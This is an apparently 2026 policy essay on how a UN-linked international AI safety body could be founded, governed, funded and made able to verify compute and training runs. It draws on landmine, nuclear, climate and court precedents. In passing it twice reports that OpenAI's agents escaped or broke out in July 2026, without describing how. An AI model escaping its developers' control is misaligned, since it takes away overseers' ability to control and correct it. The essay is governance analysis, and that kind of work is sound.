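In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the best-known account of how such campaigns succeed, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. By a norm they mean a shared standard of proper behaviour, such as the rule that soldiers do not shoot prisoners. They describe three stages:

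1. A norm emerges when a few committed people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it.
2. It cascades when other governments join because their peers have joined, and because staying out starts to look bad.
3. States internalise it when officials follow it out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it any more.

The tipping point lies between the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states.

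The September call has 32 signatories, about half of the 65 needed to reach a third of the UN's members. This comparison overstates its progress, because the signatories have agreed only to explore an institution, not to obey one. Neither the United States nor China, the critical states for frontier AI, has signed.

The theory has other limits. Nobody can identify a tipping point until after it has happened, and a cascade can reverse. Scholars have mostly studied norms that did spread, such as votes for women, so the one-third threshold may be a poor guide to those that didn't. Norms also compete. A government that refuses foreign inspectors can appeal to sovereignty, a much older norm than AI safety with many more supporters.

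### Landmines

Six aid and human rights groups launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first took up landmines under the weapons convention that now deals with autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so in May 1996 governments agreed only to tighten the existing restrictions.

Canada then invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. The negotiators met outside the UN's usual forums and could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block an agreement. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the campaign reached its tipping point around May 1997, when about 60 states supported the ban. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

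The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty still led its members to destroy tens of millions of stored mines, and it almost ended the legal trade in them. An army can do without landmines more easily than the United States can do without frontier AI, which is one reason to be careful about comparing the treaty with AI governance.

The norm against anti-personnel mines has weakened more recently. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the Ottawa Convention, which bans these mines, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Eight months later, its president asked the world to join him in controlling frontier AI.

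### The nuclear ban

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons copied much of this. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what the weapons do to people, a subject on which non-nuclear states could speak with as much authority as anyone. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

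The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none appears to have given up a weapon because of it. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, changed government soon afterwards and did not take part in the negotiations.

Nearly two-thirds of the UN's members voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, far more than the supposed tipping point. Supporters say that the treaty will stigmatise the weapons over time, as happened with landmines, and that five years is too early to judge. They may be right, but for now the treaty is the clearest warning that outvoting the countries that have frontier AI may not be enough to control it.

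### The island states

Small island states formed an alliance for climate talks in 1990. The next year, Vanuatu proposed on the alliance's behalf that rich countries pay into a scheme to compensate islands for rising seas. Rich countries resisted for three decades because they feared open-ended claims for damages.

Pakistan was chairing the main bloc of developing countries in 2022 when floods covered large parts of Pakistan. At that year's UN climate conference, the bloc got funding for "loss and damage" onto the formal agenda for the first time, and two weeks later governments agreed to create a fund. Donors have promised it less than a billion dollars, while estimates of the need run to hundreds of billions a year.

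The islands also changed the world's temperature goal. Most governments had settled on limiting warming to 2°C, but the islands insisted on 1.5°C, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement governments promised to try to meet that limit. Average warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C.

The climate talks work by consensus, which frustrated the islands but also protected them, because the large emitters needed their agreement too. The islands had a specific number to defend, and they kept sending delegates who had been at the previous meeting. Barbados, a member of the alliance, has brought some of the same practices to AI, including the demand that those who cause the damage pay for it.

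### The votes on autonomous weapons

The closest case in AI is the campaign against autonomous weapons, a subject the General Assembly has voted on every year since 2023. After voting for the first resolution in the First Committee, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to UN Press' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

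| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Usually votes in December |

These figures do not clearly show a trend. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* points out that the Assembly's total rose from 152 to 166 in a year, but the same sponsors had won 164 votes in committee in 2023. Many small missions cannot send someone to every meeting, and part of the later increase came from countries like Botswana and Grenada, whose votes the committee had not recorded a month earlier.

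It is better to compare the committee results with one another. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) record a slight fall in support, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records a recovery in 2026. So support was close to its ceiling from the start and has stayed there. Under the one-third rule, the cascade should have begun in 2023.

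The more important change was in who opposed the text. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, while Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues attribute this partly to the new American administration. China abstained in 2025.

The General Assembly's resolutions on killer robots have not become stronger. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) noted that the Assembly set up a new forum in 2024. In May 2025, 96 states attended the forum's two days of talks in New York, but the 2025 resolution only encouraged further exchanges. Most states did not want to undercut the experts' group in Geneva, whose mandate ran out in 2026.

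That group produced a text, and on 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). When the convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the text, nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban. After negotiating overnight, the conference agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

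The headline of Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, slightly overstates the failure, because states had spent more than a decade discussing these weapons without even agreeing to draft something. But Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and they will not get one.

The supporters could now leave, as Canada did in 1996. Bruun and colleagues mention the General Assembly and a separate treaty as alternatives. A separate treaty would be quicker and stricter, but the countries building the weapons probably would not join.

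### The arithmetic of 79 to 57

The General Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions without a vote in 2024. In November 2026, its Second Committee approved Russia's draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Brazil, Egypt, India and China voted in favor, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

Excluding abstentions, 79 of 136 votes were in favour, or 58 per cent. That was enough in committee, where decisions need a simple majority, but it would not be enough for a decision that needs two-thirds.

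The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the full General Assembly for recommendations on peace and security, budget questions, elections to the UN's main councils, and admitting or expelling members. Russia's draft is about development, so a simple majority should be enough. A proposal for a safety institution could need two-thirds on two grounds, because its sponsors would probably describe frontier AI as a security problem and would want the UN to pay for staff.

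The Assembly can also decide, by simple majority, that other kinds of questions require a two-thirds vote. The United States used this power in 1961 to help keep the People's Republic of China out of the UN. In 1970 a proposal to give Beijing the Chinese seat won a majority, 51 to 49, but failed because it needed two-thirds. A year later the Assembly dropped that requirement and Beijing took the seat. Opponents of an AI body could also try to impose a two-thirds requirement.

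A two-thirds majority requires two votes in favour for every vote against. With 57 opponents, the sponsors of the November draft would need 114 supporters, 35 more than they had.

| If this had happened in November | Votes for and against | Share in favour | Two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 79–57 | 58% | No |
| 35 abstainers voted yes | 114–57 | 67% | Yes, exactly |
| 12 opponents voted yes | 91–45 | 67% | Yes |
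| 18 opponents abstained | 79–39 | 67% | Yes |
| All 47 abstainers voted no | 79–104 | 43% | No, and no simple majority |

The abstainers could therefore have given the draft a two-thirds majority or defeated it, even if there were only 42 of them, as Kommersant reported.

The Western side is further from two-thirds. If the 57 opponents proposed their own text and won over every abstainer, they would have 104 votes to 79, or 57 per cent. Two-thirds of the 183 votes is 122, so they would also need 18 of the governments that had just voted with Russia.

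Governments do not vote the same way on every text. Some opponents disliked Russia's timing, and some supporters might welcome a well-funded safety body. Still, anyone drafting a proposal for such a body would do well to begin with the 47. Zambia's complaint about unfunded places at the next Global Dialogue would be among the cheapest objections for a sponsor to resolve.

### Who got an institution

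The landmine and nuclear coalitions won treaties, but neither treaty has inspectors. The landmine treaty has a small support office in Geneva, and campaigners do most of the public monitoring of compliance. The island states got an institution, but it is poorly funded.

Another Caribbean government had more success. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the General Assembly to revive an old idea for an international criminal court, mainly because it wanted help against drug traffickers. UN lawyers wrote a draft statute by 1994. In Rome in July 1998, 120 states voted for the court, 21 abstained, and seven, including the United States and China, voted against. The court opened in 2002, after 60 states had ratified the statute, but it cannot try drug trafficking.

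The coalitions that got institutions asked for a particular body, and someone wrote a detailed description of what it would do. This was true of both the court and the UN's Scientific Panel, and the island states had been asking for their money since 1991. The sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolutions have asked for talks and got those rather than an institution.

Whether the body could start work without its opponents mattered even more. The court can try people from member states even if the United States objects, and the Scientific Panel needs only experts and published research. The climate fund needs donors, so it had to wait until enough of them dropped their opposition. Supporters of the nuclear ban wanted disarmament, which only the nuclear-armed states can carry out, with or without a secretariat. Opponents' refusal to take part still weakens a body that can start without them.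 The court has struggled to reach suspects in powerful non-member states, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges.

By this standard, a coalition could set up part of what the September signatories describe. Willing governments could write testing standards, share incident reports and call a meeting when something goes wrong. Inspecting an American or Chinese laboratory, however, would resemble disarmament. Støre and Stubb have named the functions they want but have not published a draft. Trinidad and Tobago also had no draft when it proposed an international criminal court in 1989, and the International Criminal Court opened 13 years later.

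## How a safety body could be founded, governed and paid for

Some international bodies have opened much faster than the criminal court, and others more slowly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council decided to send UN weapons inspectors to Iraq, and they were at work about ten weeks later. The chemical weapons inspectorate took 17 years to set up. Much of the difference comes from the legal route used to create a body, which determines which governments have to agree and what the body can do.

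| Route | Who must agree | The most it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds | Study, advise, and test models by invitation |
| Treaty agency linked to the UN | Each state that joins | Inspect its members and rule on whether they comply |
| Framework convention with protocols | Each state that joins, and again for each protocol | Little at first, then whatever the protocols add |
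| Security Council committee | Nine Council members, with no veto | Oversee orders that bind every state |

### An organ of the General Assembly

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary organs it needs, even if the United States and China vote against them. An AI safety organ could not demand entry to a laboratory, but it could still do useful work. In December 2016, for example, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a team to collect evidence of war crimes in Syria, which Russia had been shielding with its Security Council veto. The team had a head by the following July. The Syrian government would not let the team's investigators in, so they relied on witnesses abroad, satellite images and files that others had smuggled out, and they helped prosecutors in several countries.

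An AI safety body could work in much the same way, using company disclosures, published research and models already on sale. But it would learn little about systems that companies were still testing privately, such as the agents that escaped in July 2026.

### A treaty agency

A treaty agency's inspectors could have a right of entry, but only in states that had joined the treaty. OpenAI could not join, so the United States would have to join and then make OpenAI comply under American law. A US president normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

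The drafters also have to decide how many states, and which ones, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five countries with nuclear expertise. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

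An AI treaty could take effect sooner if it didn't require ratification by the United States and China, but its agency could then open with almost no frontier laboratories to inspect. The nuclear test ban treaty has not yet taken effect, but its preparatory commission has already built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot send inspectors until the treaty takes effect. A preparatory commission for AI could similarly develop tests and train staff while it waited.

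### A framework convention

In a framework convention, states first agree on aims and a regular meeting, then leave the difficult duties to later agreements called protocols. Singapore, one of the September signatories, has suggested this route. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly five days after the leaders' call that states should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

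He thought AI might also need an institution with some of the functions of the UN's telecommunications agency and the IAEA. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a common international legal framework too. So at least two signatories seem to have a treaty in mind, which goes further than what they signed.

The best precedent is the ozone treaties. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that obliged them to do very little. In September 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone, and it took effect in January 1989. The protocol needed only 11 ratifications, but those states had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI protocol could set a similar threshold based on computing power. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a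 two-thirds threshold would make its ratification necessary, but not China's.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten existing limits by a vote that binds all of them, without another round of ratifications. This would be very useful for AI, because a threshold could be out of date before parliaments approved it.

The same method has worked less well for climate change. The climate convention's first protocol with binding targets took effect 11 years after the convention did, without the United States. Agreement on ozone was easier partly because companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a comparison of possible regimes published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, reports no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that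 lacked a ready one.

### A committee of the Security Council

The Security Council's inspectors in Iraq had stronger powers than any agency that states join voluntarily. They could go almost anywhere and destroy the weapons they found. But Iraq had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire after losing a war, and nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China.

A committee that collected governments' reports, like the one under Security Council resolution 1540, is more realistic. But it would not be independent of the Security Council, and most countries would have no seat on it.

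### How long it has taken

| Body | Starting point | Agreed text | Start of work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons inspectors in Iraq | April 1991 | April 1991 | June 1991 | About 10 weeks |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | September 2024 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 17 months |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Mid-1987 | 1988 | November 1988 | About 18 months |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947, after a provisional body from 1945 | About 2½ years |
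| UN climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | Just over 3 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years and 8 months |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17 years |

The starting points are partly a matter of choice. For example, governments had discussed chemical weapons in Geneva since the late 1960s, but they did not set up a working group on a treaty until 1980.

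An AI agency started in September 2026 would open in about May 2030 if it were set up at the IAEA's pace, or in 2043 at the pace of the chemical weapons organisation. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a researcher named Robinson has proposed a UN-convened agency by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China. That would be faster than the IAEA was set up, though not impossible if both countries wanted it.

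A safety body can also open long before it inspects anything. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway, and began broad inspections of whole countries only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

The aviation organisation's provisional start is worth copying. Governments knew that ratification would take years, so they signed an interim agreement alongside the treaty and had a temporary body working within months.

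Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The history of nuclear safety partly supports this. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late October a treaty was in force that required governments to warn each other of accidents that might spread radiation across borders. But before the accident, the IAEA already had a building, staff and member states, and it had published guidelines on what to report.

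### Who belongs, and whose vote counts

A body with universal membership gives every state a say, and Balakrishnan told the Assembly that a durable approach has to give all states a meaningful stake. A body with limited membership can decide faster. Many organizations combine the two models by having all members meet once a year while a smaller board takes most decisions.

Choosing the board is the hard part. On the IAEA's 35-member board, the outgoing board picks 13 members as the most advanced in nuclear technology, either worldwide or in their own region, and the full membership elects the other 22. The main nuclear powers are therefore very unlikely to lose their seats, but they have no veto. Under the same rules, the United States and China would certainly qualify for an AI board, and the regional rule would bring in the most advanced African and Latin American countries.

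Equal votes are simple, but Washington would probably reject them. The International Monetary Fund instead uses weighted voting, which gives more votes to members with a bigger stake. Its biggest decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16 per cent, can block them alone. If an AI body weighted votes by computing power, the United States would win every vote by itself, and other countries would have little reason to join.

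The Montreal Protocol has a better rule. If its members cannot reach consensus on tightening a limit, they need a two-thirds majority overall, plus separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. An AI body could similarly require separate majorities among states with frontier developers and states without them. But with only two countries in the first group, each would have a veto. The rule would be more useful once five or six countries had frontier developers.

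Drafters also have to decide what happens when members cannot agree. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can ask for a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a divided or slow council cannot block it. But no government has ever asked for one. The threat alone may deter cheating, or governments may be reluctant to accuse each other formally and invite the same treatment.

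### Companies and staff

Companies could sit on a safety body as voters, advisers or observers. In the International Labour Organization, each country's delegation includes an employer representative and a worker representative, who vote separately from their government. In the UN's telecommunications agency, companies pay to join the technical work, but only governments vote on treaties. The telecommunications arrangement seems safer for AI, because the body could get the help it needs from companies' engineers without giving a handful of very rich companies a vote on their own regulation.

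A safety body would also have to give AI companies a reason to participate. In February 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a workshop with the UN's AI advisers. The summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, notes that AI companies, unlike airlines, do not have to share information to take part in the market. A treaty could change this by making a licence or access to chips conditional on sharing information.

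Workshop participants also thought attracting and keeping experts might be expensive. The UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one, so it could not match the pay at a frontier laboratory. It could borrow specialists from national testing institutes, as the IAEA borrows nuclear experts whose governments keep paying them. But most would come from the few countries that have such institutes, and China might not want to show its models to someone on the British government's payroll.

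A safety body need not have many inspectors. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, about 100 officials enforce the chemical weapons treaty, and the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear sites, although testing one model may take longer than checking one reactor.

### Paying for it

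Under assessed contributions, each member owes a fixed share of the budget. The UN bases the shares mainly on the size of each economy, so the United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If a safety body used the same scale and cost €100 million a year, a little more than the chemical weapons organisation costs, the United States would owe €22 million and Barbados less than €10,000.

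This is a bad time to ask the UN for that money. Members owed its regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the Assembly cut the 2026 budget by about 7 per cent, to roughly $3.45 billion. Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN faced financial collapse. A new Assembly organ would compete with existing programmes for funds, and developing countries would object if the money came out of development work. A treaty agency would have its own budget, so the UN's cuts wouldn't affect it, but it would still be short of money if a large member stopped paying.

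Voluntary contributions are easier to start with. The Syria team began on donations and moved to the regular budget about three years later. The danger is that donors choose what to fund. If Norway and Germany paid for a safety body, critics in Beijing and Washington could call it a European project. If companies paid, few people would trust its tests.

*Article III*, part of a draft treaty from the campaigners behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would combine the two. Members would pay for the agency's core work on a scale based on the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling, and could donate extra for safety research and training. That split is sensible because inspections, above all, should not depend on voluntary donations.

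Compulsory levies on companies could also fund the body. Since the 1970s, companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea have paid into an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. A similar charge on the largest AI training runs would be tiny compared with the cost of the chips. Governments would set the rate, so a company could not cut its payments after an unwelcome report.

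### What the published designs propose

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, including Altman, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick open a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment with that proposal, but they expect several overlapping institutions to develop instead of one agency.

In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos counted seven kinds of proposed institution in the academic literature. These would build scientific or political agreement, coordinate or enforce rules, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or share benefits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several scholars who would combine parts of existing bodies. Academics are therefore less attached to the idea of an "IAEA for AI" than politicians' speeches might suggest.

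The fullest design for a UN-style system comes from a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making decisions legitimately, with a safety protocol as an early priority. The protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk to global public safety:

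1. Negligible risk: no common rules.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until someone finds a way to make it safe enough.

A council of governments would set the thresholds and decide on enforcement, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the standards, approve national licensing bodies and monitor compliance. There would also be the joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. A core group of states could start the protocol, which should eventually apply everywhere.

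This design usefully separates the scientific question of how risky a system is from the political question of how much risk to accept. When scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that governments act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. They mention that nuclear plants typically must keep the chance of severe reactor core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, so the cautious rule could push many models into the top two levels. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open how the council would vote and who would pay for five institutions.

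In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, written for the UN's own university, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) propose a much more limited UN body. They argue that governments cannot copy any existing institution, and that the body should build norms and consensus instead of regulating. Their main reason is that the UN has little technical capacity, while a few companies, mainly American, have most of the expertise and computing power.

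Some of their norms would be strict. They want the UN to argue for halting dangerous research and to submit companies' safety plans to international scrutiny, which they see as a way to buy time until regulators are more capable. Three years later the UN still has no team that tests frontier models, so their caution has held up fairly well. But a body that only builds norms would have had no power over OpenAI before its agents broke out.

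Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about enforcement in a more recent design, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in November by the law and policy journal Just Security. They argue that states can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. Rules about process suit a treaty because an auditor can more easily establish whether a company ran a required test than whether its model is safe. But a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

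Other designs give states stronger reasons to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would have an international agency monitor each country's rules for frontier developers. Countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. The aviation agency similarly audits governments' safety oversight, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose oversight is too weak. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would use the national safety institutes as auditors once a model needed more than a set amount of computing power.

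In its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, proposes an agreement that would begin with the United States and China. The two countries would agree to monitor or prohibit large training runs and to restrict some research, and other countries would join later. An executive council would control verification and could change the agreement.

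The Oxford comparison also considers an international monopoly, in which one shared project would do all the most advanced work. This would need less intrusive monitoring than national projects that check on each other, but states would have to give up some sovereignty. American officials proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The comparison concludes that it is too soon to say which of a monopoly, a verification regime or a non-proliferation regime is the most feasible.

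| Design | What it would gain | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A response for every level of risk | Simplicity, since it needs up to five institutions |
| Hausenloy and Dennis | Wide support and an early start | Any power to stop a developer |
| Martin and Kelly | Duties that auditors can check | A guarantee that a compliant company's model is safe |
| Belfield | A strong reason to adopt rules | Equal access to chips, which developing countries want |
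| MIRI | The two countries that matter most | An early say for everyone else, and faster AI progress |
| International monopoly | Less intrusive monitoring | National control over the most advanced AI |

### An example: a model crosses a threshold

Suppose a company in California tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help. Suppose also that governments have already agreed to treat this ability as a capability threshold, and that the company is honest about the result. The procedures below are invented, but most have precedents.

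| | Assembly organ | Treaty agency, with the United States as a member |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it | The organ, if the company or the US government chooses to tell it | The US government, which must tell the agency within 24 hours |
| Who checks the result | The organ's experts, using whatever the company shares | Agency staff and American testers, who repeat the test together |
| Who meets | The organ's board, or all 193 states | The agency's executive council, within days |
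| Who decides | The company and the US government | The council, by a vote |
| What follows | A warning and published advice | A binding order, such as tighter security or a delayed release |
| What happens after a refusal | Bad publicity | A formal finding of non-compliance, then perhaps the Security Council |

The Assembly organ could do more good than the table shows. If it heard about the model on Monday, it could warn health ministries on Tuesday, and a hospital in Barbados could fix its weak points before anyone used the model to exploit them. The organ's board could advise the company to delay the release, and the Secretary-General could take the matter to the Security Council. But if the company released the model anyway, the organ could only say that it disapproved.

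The treaty's 24-hour deadline comes from the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. A government must report an outbreak within a day of judging that it may be an international emergency. The organisation's director-general then hears from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an emergency, without needing a vote of member states. An AI agency could give its head the same power to declare an emergency and leave the decision on restrictions to the council.

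The council might then apply something like the CIGI levels. If it judged the risk manageable, the company would need a licence and have to protect the model's weights from theft. If it judged the risk unacceptable, the company would have to stop work on the model. The US government would enforce either decision, because the agency has no police.

A safety body could not rely on the UN Security Council to act if the US government refused to comply. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the IAEA's board didn't report the case to the Council until February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An AI model could be obsolete in a quarter of that time, and the United States could veto any sanctions against itself. A treaty agency would therefore need penalties of its own, such as suspending a member's vote or, in Belfield's design, its chip imports. Suspending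 chip imports would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

If the United States had never joined, the treaty agency would depend on the company's goodwill, much like the Assembly organ, and would have taken several years longer to reach that position.

Both bodies would also have to decide how much to tell their members. A full report to 193 governments would help hospitals, but every intelligence service could also use it to work out which model to steal. One solution is to send each country only what it needs to protect its own networks and keep the test results within a small technical team. Small states would then have to trust a summary, much as they now have to trust the US government, but they would have helped choose the people who wrote the summary.

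Finally, the company might not think it had anything to report. The Royal Society workshop found it unclear what counts as an AI incident, and whether near misses qualify. In this example the model has not attacked anyone, so a duty to report "incidents" would probably not cover it. The drafters would need to add a separate duty to report dangerous test results.

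## Could a safety body check anything, with or without the United States and China?

A duty to report dangerous test results works only if someone can tell when a company has withheld them. That depends first on what the available methods can detect, and then on which governments let inspectors use them.

Suppose governments agree that developers must declare any training that uses more than a set amount of computing power before it begins, and must test the finished model before releasing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking such a rule in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared training happened as the company described it, and that no undeclared training took place.

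The second task is harder, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared nuclear material where it should have been. Iraq was meanwhile working on a bomb in other buildings at the same site.

### Counting chips and data centres

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, which is physical and measurable, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Each government could therefore declare the large data centres on its territory, who owns them and how many chips they hold. Analysts would compare the declarations with sales records, customs data and satellite images. If chipmakers had sold a country 500,000 chips and its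 government declared 400,000, the analysts would ask the government about the other 100,000.

The board also describes a check on individual training runs, which it considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body of a run, and the cloud company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before switching them on. The check would do less to restrain developers that rent chips in a country outside the system, or that own their data centres and so would be confirming their own notifications.

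Inspectors could then watch for changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible in under two years. There is a good precedent from the Cold War, when American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Counting chips misses smuggled ones and small sites. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. But 5,000 chips could go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. A developer could link several such sites, though training across them would be slower.

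Small sites also matter more every year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a slower decline than some recent estimates. After three years, a company would need only one twenty-seventh of the computing power to match a model that had just crossed the threshold. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover more companies and universities, and sites that are easier to hide. A threshold based on computing power alone is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but an increasingly poor measure of which ones are dangerous.

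### Checking what the chips did

A safety body could not tell what chips are doing just from knowing where they are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

An inspector could instead ask for the training records, which show the code, the data, the number of chips and how long they ran. Accurate records might reveal a skipped safety test or a month of unexplained heavy chip use. But the company writes the records, so it could edit them to hide a violation. Rules based on training computation already rely on companies' own figures, because no technical method yet exists for verifying training, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang.

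Researchers want to make such records hard to fake while protecting trade secrets. As Lawfare explains, one side can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that it used the right code and data. Baker and colleagues describe some of the techniques, and more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed others in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

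| Technique | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip produces a signed record of the software it ran | Inspectors have to trust the chip's maker, and someone with physical access may defeat it |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
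| Recomputation | Inspectors repeat a sample of the work and compare the results | The same calculation can give slightly different results each time |
| Power sensors | Meters show whether electricity use fits the declared work | The picture is rough |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The company proves mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs | Making the proof has taken far longer than the calculation itself |

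Many of these techniques are not ready for large-scale use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip-based methods and external devices until research makes substantial progress. The UN board reported that experts' estimates for chip-based verification between rival states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", which is too wide a range for anyone to promise governments a date.

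The trials are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering firm's own pilot of recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds these tools, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a more demanding trial in which a government-funded team attacks its system and publishes the results, including the failures. Even if the tools work on a few racks, much work would remain before they could be used on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

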